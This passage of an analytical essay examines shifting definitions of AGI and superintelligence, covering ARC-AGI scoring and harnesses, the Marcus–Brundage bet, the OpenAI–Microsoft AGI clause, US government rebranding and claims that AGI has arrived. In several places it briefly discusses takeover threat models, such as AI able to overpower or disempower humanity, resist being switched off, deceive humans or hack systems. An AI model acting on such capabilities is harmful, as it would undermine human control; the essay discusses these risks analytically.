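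Making a test easier can be legitimate too. Metaculus could reasonably drop the model car task from its question about general AI if it wanted to ask only about mental abilities. It would be much less reasonable for a company to drop a requirement because its new AI system couldn't meet it.

Dropping chess as a test mostly didn't move the goalposts, because most people had treated it only as a sign of intelligence. Whether dropping the Turing test moves them depends on what each person said about it beforehand. People who treated passing as a sign that a machine could do a person's job can justify dropping the test by citing the poor results on the Remote Labor Index in the year GPT-4.5 passed. Those who said that any machine that passed would be intelligent need to explain why they changed their minds if they now reject the test.

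### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are a harder case, because their organisers have replaced them twice. Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but is harder for AI. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes both as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", since the solver gets all the information at the start.

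ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

The first version of ARC-AGI remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on it, and 88% when ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lifted its limits on computing power. A year later, the best of the small open-source systems in ARC Prize's annual competition scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, though larger commercial models didn't face the same restrictions. No frontier model scored even 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test was released, but GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% within six months.

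Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls things like its memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness even with reasoning effort set to "none". That is far above its best Standard score, so better memory helped much more than extra reasoning did.

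OpenAI had pushed for something like this. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness was holding back the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning retained and its conversations condensed, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted such settings if they were available to all users, had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3, and were clearly reported along with the cost.

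Adding the new harness was defensible because the people who played the games could remember their earlier moves without writing them down. It still looks a lot like lowering the bar, since a company asked for it after a low score. But ARC Prize kept the Standard harness and says a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it, which Astra hasn't yet done.

The Standard score is also the fair one to compare across companies. It was 7.8% for Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7% for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

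### ARC Prize's refusal to call it AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark", which is a narrower claim than human parity in general. ARC Prize isn't moving the goalpost, because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

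ARC Prize's earlier announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), looks more suspicious because it reported o3's success and promised a harder test in the same post. But ARC Prize still treated the result as important, telling readers that o3 should change all their intuitions about what AI could do. It also promised to check that people still found the new puzzles easy. If people can solve them and AI can't, then AI passed the first test without the general ability it was meant to indicate.

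It is less clear whether Astra has that ability. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median for players who completed the level, so it excludes anyone who got stuck. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

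But efficiency can also be measured in money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

There is also some evidence that Astra's skill at the games didn't carry over to other work. The Next Web reports that in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Astra did worse than its predecessor on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts, and its overall score was no higher. The overall score deserves little weight, because Artificial Analysis replaced that version of its index with a harder one the next day. But the drops on particular tasks are what we would expect if ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of general intelligence. ARC Prize itself says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

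If every test is only a proxy, ARC Prize could keep replacing them forever. It would be sensible to stop when nobody can design a new test that is easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The next test may not fit that pattern, because ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). Most people can't do AI research, so an AI that failed such a test might still match them at everything they can do. The test could still fit ARC Prize's definition, since some humans can do AI research, but "any skill a human can" would then mean any skill that the best specialists have. That would be a much higher bar than the earlier tests set, and ARC Prize should say so if it adopts it.

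### Ten tasks that two opponents agreed on

People can avoid much of this argument by agreeing on the tests beforehand. On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

- **Ordinary adults:** follow the plot of a new film; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without making things up; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
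- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Ten separate programs would not count, though developers may tailor a system somewhat to a task. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. A panel that both men accept will decide. The two men left out physical tasks that Marcus had proposed earlier, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

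If Brundage loses the bet, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from January 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance, but that forecast is too old to show how the bet stands now.

Marcus and Brundage have since clarified two tasks. The biographies and obituaries must now match the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries, which arguably makes that task harder. For the mathematical task, a system must now convert 20 out of 20 papers from different fields, but only papers that rely on results already in computer-checkable libraries or close to what those libraries contain. This is easier than having to handle any proof, but 20 out of 20 is still strict, since a system with an independent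 95% chance on each paper would have only about a 36% chance of converting them all. Because these changes clarify what the tasks mean and don't respond to a machine having passed, they aren't goalpost moving.

The test was very hard from the start, though. An AI that did all the ordinary and expert tasks perfectly would score six, and Marcus would win. Even if it could also convert the proofs, it would still need a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. One reader commented that these three verge on superintelligence, and almost no human could manage any of them. Another reader, on Marcus's blog, noticed that the test could also be too lenient, because the rules don't say how often a system has to succeed, so someone could pick out a single lucky legal brief.

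Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, so a sceptic who accepted the list could not simply dismiss a win for Brundage. A win for Marcus would be much weaker evidence that AI was not general, because a system that fell one task short might be far more capable than most people. On ARC-AGI-3, failure is more informative than success, because an AI that can't learn simple games clearly lacks something that people have, while one that can learn them may still lack a great deal.

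### Driving to the Bay Area

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the Bay Area as a destination. "The Bay Area" is vague, but it is a good direction for a driver leaving Chicago, who can head west. It becomes a bad direction once the driver reaches Oakland and needs to know whether to go to San Francisco or San Jose.

When Goertzel adopted the term "AGI", "general" was clear enough because every existing system was obviously narrow. The leading models are now broad but uneven, so the word no longer settles which systems qualify. That makes it vague, but a vague word can still refer to something, as "the Bay Area" does even though people disagree about where it ends. This is a good reply to people who call the concept of AGI incoherent.

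Some definitions of AGI are incoherent if taken literally, such as the "any task" version that Majumdar criticises. But that doesn't make other definitions incoherent, and a list of tasks like Marcus and Brundage's avoids this problem.

Arguments about what counts as AGI are weak evidence that it is close. People may argue about a definition because systems are close to meeting it, or because it was vague from the start. Researchers were already proposing very different definitions of machine intelligence when no system came near meeting any of them.

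Irving's comparison also has a limit. San Francisco and San Jose are only about an hour apart, but the different things people call AGI may be much further apart. A system could pass ARC-AGI-3, or do eight of the ten tasks, and still be years away from being able to overpower humanity, or it might never get there. Someone worried about that ability therefore can't tell how close it is from hearing that AI has nearly reached AGI.

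## How developers and governments have changed their definitions

Marcus and Brundage's bet is for a fairly small sum, but OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which billions of dollars could have depended on a similar question, whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

### The charter and the first licence

In its 2018 charter, which contains the economic definition of AGI, OpenAI also made a promise that depended on that definition. If another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI therefore had a reason to be slow to admit that a rival was close, and it could avoid the promise by deciding that the rival's values weren't good enough.

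The term "AGI" gained commercial consequences in 2019, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). When Microsoft invested in OpenAI that year, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

The clause was meant to keep an investor from owning the rights to AGI, because OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit whose mission was for AGI to benefit everyone. But "most economically valuable work" is a very vague condition for ending a commercial licence. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, since it could then keep its best technology or sell it to Microsoft's competitors, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration. In practice, OpenAI couldn't declare AGI lightly, because it depended on Microsoft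 for money and computing power.

### AGI as $100 billion

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a definition of AGI that was easier to measure, based on profit. According to a report by The Information that Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

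This definition depends only on how much money a system can earn for shareholders. The reported wording has no time limit, so a fairly ordinary product that could earn $5 billion a year for twenty years might qualify. However, a system that could do everyone's job might not qualify if several companies sold equally good systems and competition pushed the price down to the cost of running them.

The definition makes much more sense as a way to protect an investment. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, and the threshold made it much harder for OpenAI to end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI before it had a system that could pay those returns in full. The two companies could still easily disagree about whether a system met the threshold, because the test was whether it could generate the profits, which required a forecast.

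The charter stayed in force, so OpenAI had two definitions of AGI at once. Someone who heard that OpenAI expected AGI soon had no reason to think of the profit threshold, which the companies hadn't made public.

### Five levels and an unhelpful word

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of five levels for tracking its progress:

1. chatbots;
2. "reasoners", which solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate;
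3. agents, which can act on someone's behalf for days;
4. "innovators", which help to invent things;
5. AI that can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI thought it was on the first level and close to the second. Reaching a new level did not affect Microsoft's rights, so OpenAI could announce progress without starting a dispute. The levels are more informative than a single word, but the top one is still vague because it doesn't specify the kind of organization an AI must be able to run, and running a ten-person charity is much easier than running an airline.

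In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He complained that companies and people define it differently, and that defining it as doing much of the world's work is a problem because that work keeps changing. Both complaints are correct, but OpenAI's most valuable contract still depended on the term.

### From an expert panel to no trigger

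In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would have several effects:

- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure, its cloud service, would no longer be the only one through which OpenAI could offer its models to developers.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.
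- OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue.

An early declaration of AGI still favoured OpenAI, because its payments to Microsoft would end once AGI was verified. For illustration, if OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of it, each year's delay in verification would be worth $10 billion to Microsoft. But OpenAI could no longer end the payments by declaring AGI on its own. A declaration had also become less risky for Microsoft, because the agreement let it keep using OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

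On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that "the contractual definition of AGI" was unchanged, but they didn't repeat the definition. People outside the two companies therefore couldn't tell whether the panel would judge a system by whether it did most human work or by whether it could make $100 billion.

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would go on paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, however far its technology advanced, but with a limit on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison reasonably concludes that the contract's AGI clause no longer applies.

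The change capped OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and left it free to sell elsewhere, which it could previously have gained only through a declaration of AGI. Microsoft no longer faced the risk that a panel would end the payments early. As a result, neither company had much left to gain under the contract from an early or late declaration.

Just over four months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to an Axios report quoted in the newsletter Tech Trenches. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Over eight years, OpenAI had described AGI in terms of work, profit and something like a spiritual aim, and had kept the description based on work in its charter.

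### Superintelligence from Meta and Microsoft

Companies have also given new meanings to "superintelligence". In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and promised "personal superintelligence", which would know people well and help them to achieve their own goals, create things and be better friends. He wrote mostly about who would have this AI and what they would do with it, and said little about how capable it would have to be. A chatbot could presumably help someone to be a better friend without greatly exceeding human intellect in virtually every domain.

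Microsoft announced its version, "humanist superintelligence", in November 2025, shortly after the new agreement with OpenAI freed it to pursue AGI on its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described very advanced AI that would always serve people, stay within limits and often specialise in one field. One of his examples was medical superintelligence. Bostrom's definition excludes a system that is superhuman only at medicine, just as it excludes the chess computer Deep Blue.

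Suleyman's definition of humanist superintelligence also includes human control. This is sensible as a statement of what Microsoft wants to build, but it gives no reason to think that Microsoft can keep such a system under control, because a system that escaped would not count as humanist superintelligence.

### Superintelligence as another word for AI

The US government has gone further and used "superintelligence" for all AI. Speaking at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Donald Trump said that "artificial" made the technology sound fake and that his government would say "super intelligence" instead. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke the next day of "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence". A listener using Bostrom's definition would have misunderstood him, because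 nobody had built a superintelligence in that sense.

Trump made the change official a week later, in an executive order that Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full. The order justifies the new name by citing the capabilities of "today's frontier systems", but it defines Super Intelligence as whatever an existing law calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, so it would include a spam filter.

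The order therefore gives a reason for renaming the most capable systems and applies the new name to all of them. According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute and imposes no obligations on private parties, although Trump posted in October that the White House considered people who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what US companies tell investors, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) points out that a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Under such a rule, a company that wanted to warn its investors about superintelligence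 in Bostrom's sense would need a different term for it.

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. The signatories included Amodei, whose own term is "powerful AI". The accord is a single page of voluntary commitments, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. It asks companies to:

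- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee all this.

The commitments apply to every company that trains and deploys "frontier models", meaning the most advanced models of the day, and none of them depends on a model exceeding human intelligence. The measures against hacking are relevant to the strategic sense of AGI, but they would be just as relevant to a model that was good only at hacking. The six companies agreed to audit the kind of software they were already selling, although anyone who reads the title in Bostrom's sense might think they had agreed on how to handle minds far more intelligent than ours.

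The choice of word also affects how agreements between governments sound. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If "super intelligence" has the meaning given in Trump's order, the two names describe the same thing. If it has Bostrom's meaning, only the American name suggests that the governments agreed to discuss the dangers of vastly superhuman machines.

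### A bill that bans two things

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used the word in a much more traditional way when they introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September. In a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, give two definitions, and an AI system that meets either one counts:

- It has, or someone could easily modify it to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks.
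- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The second definition is almost exactly the strategic sense of AGI. The bill states it separately, which leaves open whether human-level AI could overpower people and whether other AI could too.

The first definition is much broader than Bostrom's, because "match" requires no superiority and "a broad range" is much less than "virtually all domains". A prosecutor could argue that some current models already qualify. The bill includes prison sentences of up to 20 years and would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar probably don't intend the definition to cover current models, because the bill would separately pause the development of advanced AI until the agency had written its rules, and that pause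 would hardly be necessary if the permanent ban already covered such systems.

The wording given to the press was stricter. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition that requires AI to *exceed* human performance across *most* domains. The difference could matter greatly to a company whose model matches people at most things and exceeds them at some. It may have no effect soon, because the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

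The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. A system could have one of these abilities and still be far from superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, so this part of the ban depends less on what "superintelligence" means.

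Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Casar replied the same week that experts were warning that superintelligence could kill countless people, "But Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it." Trump apparently meant AI in general, while the experts meant something far more capable, so Casar's reply mixes two meanings of the word. The two men also disagree about policy, because Trump opposes slowing down advanced AI, whatever it is called.

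| Use of the word | What it covers | Does it match Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's "personal superintelligence" | AI that helps people with their own goals | It could, but the uses described don't require it |
| Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" | Very capable AI under human control, often in one field | Not if it is limited to one field |
| Trump's executive order | Everything that US law calls AI | No |
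| White House Accord | Frontier models | No |
| US-China dialogue | AI, going by China's name for it | No |
| Sanders and Casar, first definition | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | It includes Bostrom's superintelligence and much weaker AI |
| Sanders and Casar, second definition | AI able to disempower humanity | No, though a superintelligence might well qualify |

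### Commercial interest or honest revision

One explanation for these changes is that people define the words to suit their interests. Siegler (2026) thinks AGI has become a marketing term (*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Another explanation is that people defined the words vaguely when the technology was distant, then revised the definitions once real systems showed their flaws.

The contract is weak evidence for either explanation, because companies negotiate contracts to protect their money, and the profit threshold was not a serious attempt to understand intelligence. Removing AGI from the agreement is also consistent with both explanations. A company would want the term out of its contracts if it had honestly concluded that the term was too vague, or if it wanted to sell its models through more cloud providers.

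OpenAI's public statements don't closely match its interest in the contract. When declaring AGI could have ended its payments to Microsoft, Altman played the term down. Brockman welcomed the AGI era only after that incentive had gone. But claiming AGI before April 2026 would have invited a dispute with Microsoft and a panel review, whereas by September the claim brought publicity without either. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI had also confirmed in June that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. The newsletter calls these dates "a sequence, not a motive", which is fair, since a company would naturally talk about AGI when launching a strong new model even if no money were involved.

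OpenAI's choice of tests is more informative. Its launch materials for Astra included many benchmark results but none for GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks, which is closer to the charter's definition than puzzles or mathematics are. There could be an innocent reason, such as problems with the test. But a company that honestly thought it was nearing the charter's goal would have good reason to report the score, and publishing even a disappointing score would be evidence that it had revised its definition honestly.

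It would also help to know whether OpenAI applied its standards to other companies. If OpenAI revised its definition honestly, it should have been just as willing to announce the AGI era if a rival had released a model as capable as Astra in September. Internal records could settle more of the question. For example, minutes showing that OpenAI's staff had criticised the charter's definition before anyone discussed its commercial consequences would support honest revision, while a proposal to change the definition because it threatened a deal would support the commercial explanation.

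The government's reason for the change is easier to identify, because Trump has said that "super intelligence" sounds better. Hindustan Times reports that the change aims to improve public opinion of AI, at a time when 71% of people in one poll preferred stricter guardrails. The government could also sincerely believe that the old name no longer fits the technology.

The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities of frontier systems, though it doesn't require the White House to publish his proposal. A definition that covered advanced models but not spam filters would suggest that the government was trying to describe a change in the technology, while one that covered everything the law already calls AI would only change the name.

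## Claims that AGI has arrived, and what they imply about risk

People have been announcing the arrival of AGI since at least 2023, when the best models were far weaker than Astra. They have usually meant that a model was broad, surprisingly clever, or able to do a lot of paid work. None of the best-known announcements was about a model that could overpower humanity, the ability that matters most to someone worried about a takeover.

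### From ChatGPT to Claude Opus 4.5

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) argues that models such as ChatGPT and Claude already had the most important property of AGI, generality. Earlier systems did tasks that their engineers had chosen, whereas these models could discuss almost any topic in dozens of languages, work with images as well as text, and pick up a new task from a description or a few examples. The essay compares them to ENIAC, a machine from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

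This is the research sense of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, and that passing a bar exam did not qualify the models to be lawyers. They argued that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, "a whole other project". In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) replied that breathless predictions about AGI were nothing new and still weren't true.

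The economist Tyler Cowen gave much less argument when he declared OpenAI's o3 to be AGI in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He told readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. His standard was "I know it when I see it". New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quotes a follow-up in which he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics, though simple questions could trick it. He added that he didn't mind if people refused to call it AGI.

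Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called this argument "half-assed". The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), took a position between the two. He suggested the term "Jagged AGI" for models that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people live and work, but so unreliable that it often takes an expert to know where they can be trusted.

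The problem with Cowen's test is that it depends on what each person expected. Someone who expected AGI to be a slightly better search engine would have concluded years earlier that it had arrived. *AGI is here*, a February 2026 post on the Alignment Forum about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, at least makes the expectations explicit by listing what its author would probably have said in 2018 that AGI could do, including novel reasoning, planning and achieving goals. But the author is recalling those expectations eight years later, after using the models, and people tend to remember their past views in ways that support conclusions they have already reached.

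In late 2025, according to Planned Obsolescence, the AI policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's economic definition. Cotra disagreed because the model couldn't, for example, run a vending machine at a profit, and because AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job. This disagreement was more useful than the one about o3 because both could check the model against the same definition. Cotra seems to have been right, since even the best models of July 2026 failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

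### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at the University of California San Diego, make the most careful case that AGI has arrived. Their comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They point out that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines in the same way.

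Johnson, writing for the university, describes three tiers of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

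Chen and colleagues say the leading models have reached the first two levels. They don't require the third for general intelligence, because hardly any people reach it and we still call people intelligent.

Philosophers quickly objected. Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argued that giving good answers can't be enough to make something intelligent. A big enough look-up table, listing every possible question with a good answer to each, could do any task that involves typing, he wrote, but nobody would call it intelligent. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thought the comparison with people was unfair because models have far more memory, data and energy. The commenter likened it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we had achieved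 flight.

Both objections may be sound as objections about intelligence, but they give little reason to worry less about danger. A look-up table that contained the right commands would still shut down a power grid, and a cannonball still does damage when it hits something.

Another reply in *Nature* works only under some definitions of AGI. Critics say that models need vastly more data than children do, and Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn is just as good as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns, so anyone who uses his definition should reject the answer.

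The objection about agency matters most for risk. Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner, also commenting on Daily Nous, found this much too quick, because he thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing new goals in new situations. Whether or not a system that only answers questions counts as AGI, it is not the kind of system that Carlsmith or Bostrom worries about.

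### Astra against the proposed tests

Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has twice announced that AGI has been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, covered the first announcement in March and noted that nobody could agree on what it meant. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Popularity is weak evidence of AGI, since plenty of popular software is not intelligent.

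Jensen Huang made the second announcement, "AGI has arrived", three days after the launch of Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Huang had sold the chips that trained the model, and that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Nvidia had also put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. None of this makes Huang wrong, as the article says, but it is a good reason to want evidence beyond his word.

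Brockman was more cautious, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web does attribute a definition to Brockman, "systems generally smarter than humans", and says it comes from OpenAI's charter, but the charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

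The closest thing to a criterion is in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), recorded before the launch. Thompson suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. For him, what mattered was whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs, even if it did so by writing notes to itself. Hendrycks and colleagues treat similar methods as workarounds, so the same model could satisfy Brockman and still score zero for memory storage on their test.

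With no definition to check Astra against, the AGI Society used tests that researchers have proposed. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Some of the other proposed tests involve physical tasks, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

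Nobody had tried Astra on many of these tests, so for Turing's imitation game the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. According to the comparison, Astra also shouldn't be credited with everything OpenAI's systems can do. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

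The society concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Adding more scores can't fix that, because people still have to decide which tests matter. Someone interested in jobs would pick the Nilsson Employment Test, which measures whether machines can do the work people are paid for. But even a perfect score on tests of general intelligence wouldn't show whether Astra could resist being switched off, so someone interested in takeover would need other evidence.

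The consultancy Forrester did have a definition, published 13 months earlier. Its paper *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says that Astra now meets that definition, but only just, because the model loses what it learns at the end of each run. Setting the definition beforehand was sensible, but the definition was easy to meet. For collaboration, Forrester required only that a system clarify goals by going back and forth with the user, which it says today's models already do, though unreliably. Marcus answered Huang with a much harder list, the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage.

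| Claim | Model | Stated meaning of AGI | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | ChatGPT, Claude and others | Competence across a wide range of information tasks | Research |
| Cowen, April 2025 | o3 | "I know it when I see it" | Unclear |
| Ball, late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI's definition | Economic |
| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Leading language models | Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do | Research |
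| Brockman, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | None at the launch | Research, going by his interview |
| Huang, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | None | Unclear |

### "AGI is here and nothing terrible happened"

In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) described AGI as a technology people once imagined would "both destroy and enrich human civilization", under a headline that said the market didn't care. Readers might conclude, perhaps too quickly, that the people who expected destruction were wrong.

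That conclusion follows only for arguments that the kind of system that has arrived would lead to disaster, and most of the well-known arguments are not of that type. Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares, write about superintelligence, and both Agüera y Arcas and Norvig and Chen and colleagues say they are not claiming that superintelligence has arrived. Carlsmith considered the danger over the period to 2070, and the arguments of Karnofsky and of Kulveit and colleagues depend on AI being far more numerous or far more widely used.

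If AGI has already arrived, that counts against the arguments in which generality itself sets off a rapid explosion. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* gives a common version, in which AGI is the point where a system can repeatedly improve itself, and some expect it to surpass its creators soon afterwards. If the models of 2023 were AGI in this sense, the explosion should have happened well before now. MIRI's premise that human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence would also look weaker, though "quickly" allows for some delay.

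Defenders of these arguments can reply that the models of 2023 were not general in the sense they meant, because those models couldn't do AI research. The reply is fair in Good's case, because he counted designing machines among the abilities his machine would have. It is less convincing from someone who warned for years that "AGI" would kill everyone but never defined the term.

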